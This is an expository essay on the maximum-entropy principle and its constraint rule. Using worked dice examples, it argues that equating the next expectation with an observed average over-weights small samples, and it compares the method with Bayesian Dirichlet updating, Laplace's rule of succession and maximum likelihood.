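# Maximum-entropy prediction from observed averages, and the charge that it over-weights the data

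## What does it take to predict the next observation?

The maximum-entropy principle, proposed by the physicist E. T. Jaynes in 1957, is a rule for assigning probabilities when information is incomplete. It selects, from all the probability distributions compatible with what one knows, the one with the greatest entropy, which is roughly the most even one. The principle requires a condition on a probability distribution, but what people know is usually a record of measurements. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, describes how users of the method get from one to the other by adopting a constraint rule, which usually sets the expected value of a quantity equal to its observed average. Critics think this gives the data too much weight, especially when there are few measurements. The main alternative, Bayesian updating, starts from a prior opinion and adjusts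 it gradually in light of the observations.

Jaynes posed the standard example in lectures at Brandeis in 1962. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* reproduces a version in which a die has averaged 4.5 spots over N tosses, where a fair die should average about 3.5, and the task is to assign probabilities to the next toss. The difficulty is clearer in a smaller case, where someone throws a die twice and reports only that the average was 5, and the task is to assign probabilities to the third throw.

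Two throws that average 5 add up to 10, so they were four then six, five then five, or six then four, and neither was a one, two or three. But all six faces remain possible for the third throw, and logic alone does not determine how probable each one is.

### Beliefs, frequencies and averages

People use "probability" to mean several different things. One is a degree of belief, or how strongly a person with certain information should expect a five. Before hearing the report, someone with no reason to favour any face would give a five a probability of 1/6. Another is the frequency of fives in the data, which was 100% if the record was five-five and zero otherwise. A person who has heard only the average cannot tell which. A third is the long-run frequency, the share of fives that would emerge if the throws went on without end. It depends on the die and how it is thrown, and nobody has observed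 it. All three numbers can differ. For example, a die that would land on five 20% of the time in the long run can show no five in two throws, while an onlooker still gives a five a probability of 1/6.

The same distinction applies to averages. The sample average is the mean of the throws made, here 5. The expectation is the mean under a probability distribution, the sum of each face multiplied by its probability. If every face has probability 1/6, the expectation is 3.5, whether or not anyone has thrown the die. In *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle*, a numerical study of this kind of dice problem, Porta Mana (2009) calls the average and the expectation "very different quantities" and asks when it is reasonable to equate them.

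Over thousands of throws, the sample average will almost certainly be close to the expectation under the long-run frequencies, but over two throws it may not be. A fair die gives an average of 5 or more in 6 of the 36 possible pairs, so a reported average of 5 from two throws is weak evidence that anything is wrong with the die.

### Entropy and relative entropy

Entropy, in Claude Shannon's sense, measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$ over $m$ outcomes,

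$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

A fair coin has entropy ln 2, about 0.693. A coin with a 90% chance of heads has entropy −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, about 0.325. A coin certain to land heads has entropy zero. The maximum for a die is ln 6, about 1.792, and only the even distribution reaches it.

Relative entropy measures how far a distribution $p$ departs from a reference distribution $r$:

$$D(p\|r) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{r_i} .$$

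The relative entropy $D(p\|r)$ is zero when the distributions $p$ and $r$ are the same and positive otherwise. For the 90/10 coin measured against the fair one, it is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.368. This equals the fair coin's entropy minus the 90/10 coin's, 0.693 minus 0.325. In general, when the reference $r$ is even over $m$ outcomes, $D(p\|r) = \ln m - H(p)$, so maximising entropy is the same as minimising relative entropy to the even distribution. Relative entropy is not an ordinary distance, because swapping the two coins changes it to 0.511. Sources also differ on its sign. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback–Leibler information*, for example, uses "relative entropy" for the negative of this quantity.

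Neither formula contains $N$, the number of observations. A 90/10 distribution has the same entropy whether it is based on ten tosses or ten thousand, so any adjustment for sample size has to come from outside these formulas.

### How observations change a prediction

In Bayesian reasoning the allowance comes from Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis $h$ and data $D$,

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)} .$$

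The prior $P(h)$ is the degree of belief in $h$ before seeing the data, and the posterior $P(h \mid D)$ is the degree of belief afterward. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased, and the biased coin lands heads 90% of the time. The probability of heads on the first toss is then 0.7, the average of 0.5 and 0.9. Now suppose the first two tosses are heads. The probability of this is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.81 for the biased one, so the posterior for the biased coin is 0.81/1.06, or about 0.76. Averaging the two coins' probabilities of heads, weighted by their posteriors, gives a probability of about 0.81 for a third head.

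The two tosses in this example are not independent under the observer's beliefs. Independence would put the chance of two heads at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, but the actual figure is 0.53, because a first head is evidence for the biased coin. The order of the results makes no difference, however, since heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads both have probability 0.17. Probability assignments with this property, for any number of observations, are called exchangeable. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that exchangeability describes a person's information, not the physical process. One toss can therefore give the observer information about the next without physically affecting it.

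The coin example had two hypotheses, chosen by hand. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved around 1930 that every exchangeable assignment over an unlimited sequence of observations has the same structure, usually with a continuous range of hypotheses in place of two. Write $q = (q_1, \dots, q_m)$ for the long-run frequencies of the outcomes. Then the probability of seeing outcomes $k_1, \dots, k_N$ in that order is

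$$P(k_1, \dots, k_N) = \int q_{k_1} q_{k_2} \cdots q_{k_N}\; p(q)\, dq .$$

If we knew the long-run frequencies, we would treat the throws as independent and multiply the frequencies of their outcomes. Since we don't, we average that product over all possible frequencies, weighted by a prior $p(q)$. Fortini and Petrone illustrate this with an urn of unknown composition. Nobody picked the composition at random, but anyone who judges that the order of the draws carries no information must assign probabilities as if somebody had.

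This is why arguments about prediction turn so quickly into arguments about priors. Anyone who accepts exchangeability for an unlimited run of throws has a prior over long-run frequencies, whether or not they wrote one down, and *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) accordingly treats coherent exchangeable prediction and Bayesian updating on an unknown distribution as equivalent. The theorem leaves the choice of prior open, as Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, notes. Once someone has chosen it, the predictive distribution, meaning the probabilities for an observation not yet used as data, follows from Bayes' theorem:

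$$P(\text{next} = k \mid D) = \int q_k\; p(q \mid D)\, dq .$$

The probability of a five on the third throw is thus the posterior average of the long-run frequency of fives.

How much the data matter depends entirely on $p(q)$. If it puts all its weight on the fair die, every prediction stays at 1/6, even after a thousand sixes. With less dogmatic priors, the data eventually outweigh the prior. Fortini and Petrone give the general result that, in an exchangeable model, the predictive probability of an outcome and its observed frequency converge to the same limit with probability one. "Probability one" here means probability under the model itself, so the result guarantees little about a die that the prior had ruled out. The result also concerns infinite sequences, and the case here has only two throws.

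### The Dirichlet prior

To get numbers one needs a particular prior. The most common choice for a fixed list of outcomes is the Dirichlet prior, which in its symmetric form has a density proportional to

$$q_1^{\alpha-1} q_2^{\alpha-1} \cdots q_m^{\alpha-1}, \qquad \alpha > 0 .$$

With α = 1 the density is flat, so that all combinations of long-run frequencies are equally probable. Larger values of α concentrate it around the even distribution. Its convenience lies in the updating. If outcome $k$ has occurred $n_k$ times, Bayes' theorem multiplies the density by $q_k^{n_k}$ for each outcome, which leaves the form intact and merely raises each exponent from $\alpha - 1$ to $n_k + \alpha - 1$. The posterior average of $q_k$ is then

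$$P(\text{next} = k \mid n_1, \dots, n_m) = \frac{n_k + \alpha}{N + m\alpha} .$$

Porta Mana (2009) observes that, for a die, adding 6α imaginary throws to the record, α for each face, and reading off the frequencies gives the same prediction. The prediction always falls between the observed frequency and 1/m.

*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces a justification for the formula, beyond its convenience, to the English logician W. E. Johnson. In work published in 1932, Johnson assumed that the probability of an outcome depends only on the number of observations and how many of them showed that outcome, not on how the rest divided among the other outcomes. Given exchangeability and at least three outcomes, this assumption leads to Dirichlet predictions, except when nothing is learned from the observations. In general each outcome may have its own α, and treating the faces alike makes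 these values equal but leaves their size free.

Johnson's assumption may not hold for a real die. A weight hidden beneath the one-spot face would produce more sixes and fewer ones, so a run of sixes ought to lower the probability of a one by more than a run of threes would. The Dirichlet prior cannot represent this difference, but it is still a useful benchmark because it makes few assumptions and its arithmetic is easy to follow.

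### Laplace's rule of succession

A coin has two outcomes, and with α = 1 the formula becomes the oldest rule of this kind. Pierre-Simon Laplace took every long-run frequency of heads, from 0 to 1, to be equally probable beforehand. After $r$ heads in $N$ tosses, the probability of another head is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q^{r+1}(1-q)^{N-r}\,dq}{\int_0^1 q^{r}(1-q)^{N-r}\,dq} = \frac{r+1}{N+2} .$$

After two heads in two tosses, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is the integral of $q^3$ divided by the integral of $q^2$, both from 0 to 1. This is (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4, while the observed frequency of heads was 1. *Elementary parameter estimation*, a set of reader's notes on Jaynes's textbook, gives the usual interpretation that the flat prior counts as one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, so the record becomes three heads in four tosses.

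Laplace's own illustration of the rule drew much ridicule. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. Zabell points out that those who mock this usually omit Laplace's next sentence, which says the number is incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs days and seasons. The rule is for someone who has seen the repetitions and knows nothing else.

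The flat prior is a substantive assumption. It gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 1, so, as Zabell shows, no number of sunrises can make it probable that the sun will always rise. It also suits ordinary coins badly, because most people who have handled coins would put the chance of a third head very near one half. The formula can match their judgment with a larger α. With α = 50, it gives 52/102, or 51%.

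### The third throw

For the die, the report gives an average, but the Dirichlet formula requires counts. The solution is to compute the prediction for each possible record and weight it by that record's probability.

With α = 1, each face has probability 1/6 on the first throw. On the second, the same face has probability 2/7 and each other face 1/7. Before the average is reported, five-five therefore has probability 2/42, and four-six and six-four have 1/42 each. Given an average of 5, the first two throws are equally likely to have been two fives or a four and a six. If they were two fives, the formula gives the five a probability of 3/8 on the third throw and every other face 1/8. If they were a four and a six, it gives those two faces 2/8 each and the rest 1/8 each. Averaging the two cases gives 25% for the five, 18.75% each for the four and the six, and 12.5% each for the one, the two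 and the three, which matches Porta Mana's 2009 tables. In the same tables, the five has probability 18.0% when α = 5, and every face is within about a fifth of a percentage point of 1/6 when α = 50.

With α = 1, two throws averaging 5 raise the expected value of the third from 3.5 to 3.875. Maximum entropy with the usual constraint rule instead sets it to 5, which gives a six a probability of 47.8%.

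## How does maximum entropy turn an average into a prediction?

The method that gives a six a probability of 47.8% began in physics. Jaynes was a graduate student of statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of gases and solids from the statistics of their particles, when he came across Shannon's work on information in the Princeton library. According to Holmes's *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, he was very struck that Shannon had derived an entropy formula that applied well beyond thermodynamics. In 1957 Jaynes published "Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics", which treats statistical mechanics as a problem of inference. Someone who knows only a system's average energy should choose the distribution over its possible states with the greatest entropy, and the standard formulas of statistical mechanics follow from that choice. He proposed the same principle for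 inference in general.

Jaynes meant the die in his Brandeis lectures as a small example of this, with spots in place of energy. In his original wording, someone has tossed the die "a very large number N of times" and the average was 4.5 (quoted in van Enk, 2014, *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*).

### The constraint rule

Jaynes's solution starts with a condition. He asks what the principle gives "if we interpret the data as imposing the mean value constraint", which for this die is the equation $\sum_i i\,p_i = 4.5$. This equation comes from the constraint rule, which in its usual form is

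$$\sum_i p_i f_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x_n) .$$

Here $f$ is the quantity of interest (for the die, the number of spots), $f_i$ is its value for outcome $i$, and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the observations. The left side is the expected value of $f$ for the next observation, and the right side is the sample average. The second step, maximising entropy, selects one distribution from the many that satisfy this equation.

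A person can accept either step without the other. Uffink points out that different constraint rules, combined with the same entropy principle, lead to very different probabilities. For example, suppose we required only that the expectation lie within 1.2 spots of the sample average, which is the standard error for two throws of a fair die. After two throws averaging 5, maximizing entropy would then give an expectation of about 3.8 and a probability of about 21% for a six.

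Textbooks tend not to separate the steps. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) starts from the mean of some observations, asks how to find a distribution "achieving this mean", and answers with maximum entropy. Only the use of entropy looks like a choice, because the question already includes the constraint rule. A commenter on the forum post *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates* describes the Bayesian alternative, the calculation over possible past records that gave a five a 25% probability on the third throw. The commenter calls it "very different from doing constrained optimization".

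### Maximising entropy under the constraint

Write $F$ for the value that the expectation must have. The problem is to maximise $H(p)$ subject to $\sum_i p_i = 1$ and $\sum_i p_i f_i = F$. The standard tool is Lagrange multipliers. We add each constraint to the quantity being maximised, multiplied by an unknown constant:

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \mu\Big(\sum_i p_i - 1\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_i p_i f_i - F\Big) .$$

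Setting the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ to zero gives

$$-\ln p_i - 1 + \mu + \lambda f_i = 0 ,$$

so $p_i$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda f_i)$. Since the probabilities must sum to one,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\lambda f_i}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \sum_j e^{\lambda f_j} .$$

Distributions of this form make up an exponential family. If we minimise relative entropy to an uneven reference $r$ instead, the same steps give $p_i \propto r_i e^{\lambda f_i}$. With several constraints, the exponent becomes a sum with one multiplier per constraint.

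A zero derivative does not by itself prove that this is the maximum. To check, call the solution $p^*$ and let $p$ be any other distribution with the same expectation $F$. Because $\ln p^*_i = \lambda f_i - \ln Z$, its average depends only on the expectation of $f$, and so it is the same under $p$ as under $p^*$. Loukas and Chung (2022), in *Entropy-based Characterization of Modeling Constraints*, use this fact in their own derivations. It follows that

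$$H(p^*) - H(p) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p^*_i} = D(p\|p^*) ,$$

which is positive unless the two distributions are identical. No other distribution that meets the constraint has as much entropy.

To find $\lambda$, we differentiate $\ln Z$:

$$\frac{d \ln Z}{d\lambda} = \sum_i p_i f_i = F .$$

Differentiating again gives the variance of $f$, which is positive. The expectation therefore always increases with $\lambda$, from the smallest value of $f$ to the largest, so every $F$ strictly between those limits has exactly one $\lambda$. That $\lambda$ usually has no simple formula, so one finds it numerically.

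### The loaded die

When $\lambda$ is zero, all six faces are equally probable and the expectation is 3.5. A positive $\lambda$ makes the high faces more probable, and a negative one the low faces. (van Enk and some others write the multiplier with the opposite sign.) If two throws average 5, we need the $\lambda$ that makes the expectation 5. A $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives 4.77 and 0.7 gives 5.10, and narrowing the range leads to about 0.630. Each face is then $e^{0.630}$, or about 1.88, times as probable as the face below it. For Jaynes's average of 4.5, Predictive Science Lab finds a $\lambda$ of 0.371, which makes the ratio about 1.45.

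| Sample average | One | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 3.9% | 7.2% | 13.6% | 25.5% | 47.8% |

Many distributions have an expectation of 5. One gives a five with certainty and has an entropy of zero. Another splits the probability evenly among four, five and six, and has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.099. The maximum-entropy distribution has an entropy of 1.367 because it spreads some probability over the low faces as well. Keeping the expectation at 5 then requires a lot of weight on the six, which makes it almost twice as probable as a five. A six is therefore the most probable face, even though the two throws may not have included one.

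### The missing N

The calculation takes only $F$ from the data and does not use the number of throws. Two throws that total ten and two million throws that total ten million therefore give the same six probabilities, even though they are very different evidence about the die. An average of 5 is unremarkable for two throws of a fair die, but over two million throws the standard error is 0.0012 spots, so a fair die would practically never average 5.

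Jaynes specified a very large number of throws, for which the sample average is a good guide to the expectation. But $N$ appears only in the description of the problem, and the solution would be the same if he had specified two throws.

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, suggests judging the reliability of a predicted quantity by its variance under the maximum-entropy distribution. For the die that averaged 5, this gives the next throw a standard deviation of 1.26 spots, again whatever the value of $N$. The standard deviation measures how much single throws vary, not how well anyone knows the expectation. Van Enk remarks that Jaynes printed his die probabilities to five digits without error bars.

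### Adding more constraints

Suppose the report gives both throws, a four and then a six, instead of only their average. We can then apply the constraint rule to other quantities too. For example, the squares average (16 + 36)/2 = 26, so we could require the expected square to be 26 as well as the expected value to be 5.

The extreme case is to use every frequency. For each face $k$, take the quantity that equals 1 when the die shows $k$ and 0 otherwise. Its sample average is the observed frequency $n_k/N$, and its expectation is simply $p_k$. The constraint rule then requires

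$$p_k = \frac{n_k}{N} \quad \text{for every } k .$$

Only one distribution satisfies all these equations, so there are no others to choose between by entropy. The prediction is the observed frequencies, and any face that has not come up gets a probability of zero. Loukas and Chung describe such frequencies as "learned by heart". If the only constraint is that the probabilities sum to one, maximizing entropy gives every face the same probability.

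Here is how the prediction changes as we add constraints taken from a four and a six:

| Constraints | One, two or three | Four | Five | Six | Entropy | Probability of a four, then a six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 1.792 | 2.8% |
| Average | 13.1% | 13.6% | 25.5% | 47.8% | 1.367 | 6.5% |
| Average and average square | 8.3% | 19.4% | 34.5% | 37.8% | 1.307 | 7.3% |
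| Every frequency | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0.693 | 25.0% |

The last row rules out four of the six faces after only two throws. After the same two throws, the Dirichlet prior with α = 1 gives each of those four faces a probability of 1/8.

### The same answer as maximum likelihood

The final column of the table gives the probability that each distribution assigns to the throws that occurred. This probability goes up with every constraint because maximum entropy, with the usual constraint rule, gives the same result as maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting a model to data. Maximum likelihood starts with a family of distributions that have adjustable parameters and sets the parameters to the values that make the observed data most probable. MacKay (2003) leads the reader to the equivalence through two exercises in *Maximum Likelihood and Clustering*, a chapter of his textbook on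 information theory.

Take the family $p_i = e^{\lambda f_i}/Z(\lambda)$, and suppose that the $N$ observations are independent draws from one of its members. The logarithm of their joint probability is

$$\ln P(x_1, \dots, x_N \mid \lambda) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\lambda f(x_n) - \ln Z(\lambda)\big] = N\big[\lambda F - \ln Z(\lambda)\big] ,$$

where $F$ is now the sample average. Its derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is

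$$N\Big[F - \sum_i p_i f_i\Big] ,$$

which is zero exactly when the expectation equals the sample average. The second derivative is $-N$ times the variance of $f$. That is negative, so this point is a maximum. The equation for $\lambda$ is the one that maximum entropy gave, and the family is the same, so the two methods must agree. With several constraints, the same argument applies to each multiplier in turn.

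*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) states the equivalence for when the maximum-entropy probabilities are all positive. If both throws had been sixes, the sample average would be 6, and no finite $\lambda$ would give that average. Maximum entropy would then give a six probability 1, while the likelihood would keep rising towards its limit as $\lambda$ grew. Researchers still use the equivalence. For example, *Inferring entropy production in many-body systems using nonequilibrium maximum entropy* (2025) derives its estimation method from a constrained entropy problem, then shows that maximum likelihood in the exponential family leads to the same method.

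Maximising entropy selects the family of distributions. The constraint rule then selects the member of that family that is the maximum-likelihood fit.

The likelihood also explains why $N$ is missing. In the log-likelihood, $N$ multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect which $\lambda$ is best, only how much better it is than its neighbours. The usual standard error for $\lambda$, which comes from the second derivative, is $1/\sqrt{N\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single throw under the fitted distribution. For an average of 5 the variance is 1.58, so after two throws $\lambda$ is 0.63 with a standard error of 0.56, and the fair die, at $\lambda = 0$, is only slightly more than one standard error away. After two million throws the standard error is 0.00056. Keeping only the best $\lambda$ therefore discards the information about sample size that the likelihood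 contains.

### Overfitting

A model overfits when it reproduces accidents of the sample that new observations will not share. Maximum likelihood is prone to this. MacKay gives the example of fitting several bell curves to a set of points. If one curve is centered exactly on a single point, narrowing it raises the likelihood without limit, and the fit becomes useless. With a die, the likelihood has an upper limit, because no distribution makes the recorded rolls more probable than the observed frequencies do. But each added constraint brings another adjustable multiplier, and five independent constraints are enough to reproduce all six frequencies exactly.

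Sometimes fewer constraints are enough. If both throws were fives, the average is 5 and the average square is 25. The only distribution with that expectation and expected square has zero variance, so these two constraints make a five certain on the third throw.

Maximum entropy avoids assumptions beyond its constraints, but it treats the constraints themselves as exact, so it does not filter out those that carry only noise. Jaynes shows that when a constraint merely repeats what the distribution already implied, its multiplier is zero and the prediction does not change. But a sample average almost never matches the implied value exactly, even when the mismatch is pure chance. For example, with an average of 5 as the only constraint, the expected square is 26.6. A four and a six have an average square of 26, and adding that as a second constraint changes the prediction, even though the gap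 is small.

The problem is more serious when there are many possible outcomes. Patient records that list the presence or absence of 20 symptoms allow 1,048,576 combinations. Using the frequency of each symptom and each pair of symptoms gives 210 constraints. If two symptoms never occur together in the sample, the constraint for that pair gives zero probability to all 262,144 combinations that contain both. That may well be right if both symptoms are common and the sample is large, but rare symptoms may fail to coincide by chance, and the method treats both cases alike. Loukas and Chung therefore test which constraints stand out from sampling noise before they choose a model.

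### Testable information

Jaynes held that information can serve as a constraint if it is "testable", meaning that for any proposed probability distribution, a procedure can determine unambiguously whether the distribution agrees with it. The statement that an unknown quantity is less than 6 is testable, because we can check whether a distribution gives zero probability to values of 6 or more. The statement that the quantity has at least a 90% probability of exceeding 10 is also testable. As an example of information that isn't testable, Jaynes gives the statement that a man named Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the quantity might exceed 100. This is relevant if Jones is a good judge, but no distribution satisfies or violates it.

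Jaynes also gives the example that the mean value of a certain function "in previous measurements was 1.37", which he counts as clearly testable. Under his definition, though, it is testable only once someone has adopted a constraint rule that requires the expectation to equal the observed average. Without that rule, a distribution whose expectation for the next measurement is 1.5 does not contradict a record that averaged 1.37, since samples often differ from expectations by that much.

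The same thing happens in the paper's main illustration, about where an impurity atom sits in a crystal. X-ray experiments have shown that a certain cosine of the atom's position averaged 0.3 in many previous instances. Jaynes calls this "clearly testable information" and then sets the expectation of the cosine to 0.3 to predict future instances. The equation is a good approximation because the average was taken over "many" instances, or a "very large" number in the problem of the die.

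A constraint need not come from a sample at all. The maker of a die might certify that its expected score is 4.5, or a textbook exercise might simply stipulate it, although MacKay would use Bayes' theorem even then. Physical theory can supply one too, as when a physicist specifies the average energy of a system. Jaynes also works through a coin for which the expected number of heads in $n$ tosses is given as $np$. He maximises entropy over all $2^n$ possible sequences of heads and tails, and finds that a particular sequence with $r$ heads has probability

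$$p^r (1-p)^{n-r} ,$$

which is the ordinary formula for independent tosses. Nobody has to toss the coin for this calculation. It relies only on a stated expectation and the absence of any information connecting one toss with another.

Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, separate these kinds of information. Direct observations enter through the likelihood and change probabilities by Bayes' theorem, whereas information about expected values restricts the prior, either exactly or with room for some deviation. A maker's certificate fits the description of information about an expected value well, but the report that two throws averaged 5 looks much more like an observation.

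If the maker certifies an expectation of 5, there is no sample, so the formula doesn't need a sample size $N$. But if 5 is the average of two throws, using the same formula requires a further argument for setting the expectation of the third throw equal to that average.

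## Why should the next expectation equal the last average?

One answer is that the rule follows from respecting the evidence. Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, describes maximum entropy as a choice among the distributions that fit the evidence. If the evidence is an average of 5, it can seem obvious that only distributions with an expectation of 5 fit.

But a fair die has an expectation of 3.5, and two throws of it average exactly 5 in 3 of the 36 possible pairs. The report strictly rules out only distributions under which no two throws could average 5, such as one that never gives more than a four. The fair die does fit the report badly in a looser sense, but how badly depends on the sample size $N$. The argument therefore needs the extra premise that a distribution fits only if its expectation exactly equals the reported average, whatever the value of $N$, and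 this premise is the constraint rule itself.

### Axioms for maximum entropy

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson derived the minimisation of relative entropy from a few consistency requirements on methods of inference. The physicist Ariel Caticha, who has developed the entropy method further, uses three similar criteria in *Entropic Inference* (2012). First, the method should apply to every problem. Second, it should change beliefs no more than new information requires. Third, if two systems are independent, information about one should lead to the same result whether or not the calculation includes the other.

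These derivations take a starting distribution and a constraint as given, and determine which new distribution to adopt. Someone might write down $\sum_i i\,p_i = 5$ because the maker certified it or because two throws averaged 5, and the axioms give the same answer in either case. They can't be used to judge whether the equation was a good summary of the evidence.

Another dispute is whether the axioms establish as much as their proponents think. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argues that the proofs of uniqueness are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. Rules that maximise other measures of spread, called Rényi entropies, also satisfy the requirements he considers reasonable. One such rule minimises $\sum_i p_i^2$. For a die with an expectation of 5, it gives the three a probability of 10%, the four 20%, the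 five 30% and the six 40%, and rules out the one and the two.

Changing the entropy thus lowers the probability of a six from 47.8% to 40%, but the expectation is still 5 because the constraint fixes it before the maximisation. No choice of entropy could lower it to 3.875, the figure from the Dirichlet prior with α = 1. Caticha's second criterion, if applied to the throws themselves, counts against the constraint rule, since two throws averaging 5 hardly require the expectation to move from 3.5 to 5.

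### Jaynes's argument from likelihood

Cheeseman and Stutz, in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, describe Jaynes's approach as ignoring the uncertainty in a sample average and treating the observed value as exact. He defended this in "Where do we stand on maximum entropy?", a survey of the method that he wrote in 1978. His argument, which Caticha summarises in a footnote, combines maximum entropy with maximum likelihood, roughly like this:

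1. If we maximise entropy for a fixed but unknown expectation of $f$, we get the exponential family $p_i \propto e^{\lambda f_i}$, with $\lambda$ unknown.
2. The data should settle $\lambda$, and the best value is the one that makes the data most probable.
3. For any $N$, that value makes the expectation equal to the sample average.
4. Therefore we are always justified in setting the expectation equal to the sample average.

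The third step is correct, since the likelihood peaks there for every $N$. But Uffink concluded in 1996 that Jaynes's justification of the rule was unsatisfactory, and he then investigated other ways of turning data into constraints. Caticha calls Jaynes's conclusion "doubly wrong".

One of the two faults is in the second step. The $\lambda$ that makes the data most probable need not be the most probable $\lambda$, because that also depends on how plausible each value was beforehand. With a prior $p(\lambda)$, Bayes' theorem gives

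$$\ln p(\lambda \mid D) = \ln p(\lambda) + N\big[\lambda F - \ln Z(\lambda)\big] + \text{constant},$$

where $F$ is the sample average. Setting the derivative to zero, we find that at the most probable $\lambda$

$$\sum_i p_i f_i = F + \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{d \ln p(\lambda)}{d\lambda} .$$

Caticha derives the same equation with the opposite sign for $\lambda$. The last term, which Jaynes left out, corrects for the prior. It vanishes if the prior is flat and otherwise shrinks as $N$ grows.

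How much this matters depends on the prior. Suppose our beliefs about $\lambda$ before the throws form a bell curve centred on zero, which corresponds to a fair die, with a standard deviation of 0.5. This allows for some very crooked dice, since at $\lambda = 0.5$ each face is 1.65 times as probable as the next lower face. After two throws averaging 5, the most probable $\lambda$ gives an expectation of 4.37. After 20 throws with the same average it gives 4.89, and after 2,000 it gives 5.00. If the standard deviation is instead 0.1, which is closer to what most people believe about dice, two throws averaging 5 move the expectation only from 3.5 to 3.58.

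### Which quantity, and which expectation?

The other fault is that Jaynes's first step assumes $f$ is the right quantity to constrain. Anyone who has the individual throws can also average their squares, cubes or any other function of them, and each choice leads to a different family of distributions. Caticha thinks that data alone give no reason to prefer one function over another, so the method has no constraint to impose.

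He distinguishes four situations in which people write down the same equation for an expectation.

| Type | Do we know that $f$ is relevant? | Do we know its expectation? | What Caticha recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Impose the constraint |
| B | Yes | No | Leave $\lambda$ unknown and estimate it |
| C | No | Yes | Impose the constraint, but don't count on good predictions |
| D | No | No | Require only that the probabilities sum to one |

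Even the first row guarantees good predictions only if the constraints include everything relevant to the question. For example, you can work out a gas's temperature from its expected energy, but the expected energy helps little in finding a particular molecule.

A sample average does not change a "no" in the third column to a "yes". Caticha writes, "Expected values are not experimental data." If we have only the two throws, the last row applies, and we assign equal probability to each of the six faces.

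Caticha allows one exception, which covers the running example. Someone who wants to predict the number of spots can assume that the expected number of spots is relevant. That puts them in the second row, where they should estimate $\lambda$ with a prior, as in the calculation above. They must judge case by case whether they also need the expected square.

Caticha regards bad predictions from small samples as a misuse of maximum entropy, not as a flaw in it. His remedy is to use entropy to choose the family of distributions and Bayes' theorem to choose the member. He therefore keeps the constraint rule only as an approximation for large samples, which is a large concession from a defender of the method. His remedy also requires a prior for $\lambda$, which maximising the entropy of a single throw does not supply.

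### Reproducible measurements in physics

Physicists have a better reason to equate the next expectation with the last average. Jaynes suggested that if an experimenter can reproduce a large-scale phenomenon by controlling a few conditions, then the microscopic details that differed between runs must be irrelevant to it. The controlled quantities should therefore be enough to predict it. Because a reproducible measurement gives the same value again, the last value is a good expectation for the next one.

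This argument is strong for a litre of gas, because its energy is a total over more than 10²² molecules, whose individual variations almost entirely cancel out. The average of two die throws is much less reproducible. If a fair die has averaged 5 over two throws, the chance that the next two also average 5 is only 1 in 12. With 20,000 throws, the average of a second run would typically be within 0.02 spots of the first. So, at least for dice, reproducibility supports using the observed average only when the sample is large.

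Thermal physics also relies less on the constraint rule than it may appear to. Caticha points out that physicists never know a system's expected energy. They know that it is the relevant quantity in thermal equilibrium, so they derive the exponential family with the temperature unknown, then measure the temperature with a thermometer or infer it from other data. The theory's success is good evidence for the exponential family, but not for replacing an expectation with a sample average.

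The family itself has a physical explanation that does not start from an average at all. The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives it in a critical essay on the method, *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006). Consider a small system that exchanges energy with a much larger environment, where the total energy $E$ is fixed. If the system is in a state $x$ with energy $\varepsilon(x)$, the environment has the remaining $E - \varepsilon(x)$. The probability of $x$ is proportional to the number of ways in which the environment can arrange itself with that much energy. Write $S$ for the logarithm of this number. Because $\varepsilon(x)$ is tiny compared with $E$,

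$$p(x) \propto e^{S(E - \varepsilon(x))} \approx e^{S(E)}\, e^{-\varepsilon(x)\, S'(E)} .$$

The first factor is the same for every state, so $p(x)$ is proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon(x) S'(E)}$. This is an exponential family, and the environment's temperature sets its multiplier. The system's expected energy follows from the temperature.

Nothing in a die's surroundings fixes $\lambda$ for the next throw. Van Enk similarly argues that statistical mechanics depends on physical properties that the dice problem lacks, though the mathematics is much the same. Limit theorems such as the one in *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025) derive the exponential form for dice by conditioning on an observed average, but the parameter emerges only in the limit of a long sequence.

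Shalizi also sees a difference in what physicists and data analysts can observe. A physicist has a few large-scale measurements but no record of what each molecule is doing, whereas a data analyst usually has every observation. An analyst who keeps only the average is assuming that the rest of the data contains no further information about the distribution. Someone who has heard only that two throws averaged 5 never had the individual results to discard. Like the physicist, they lack the details, but their average covers two throws rather than 10²² molecules.

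### Large samples

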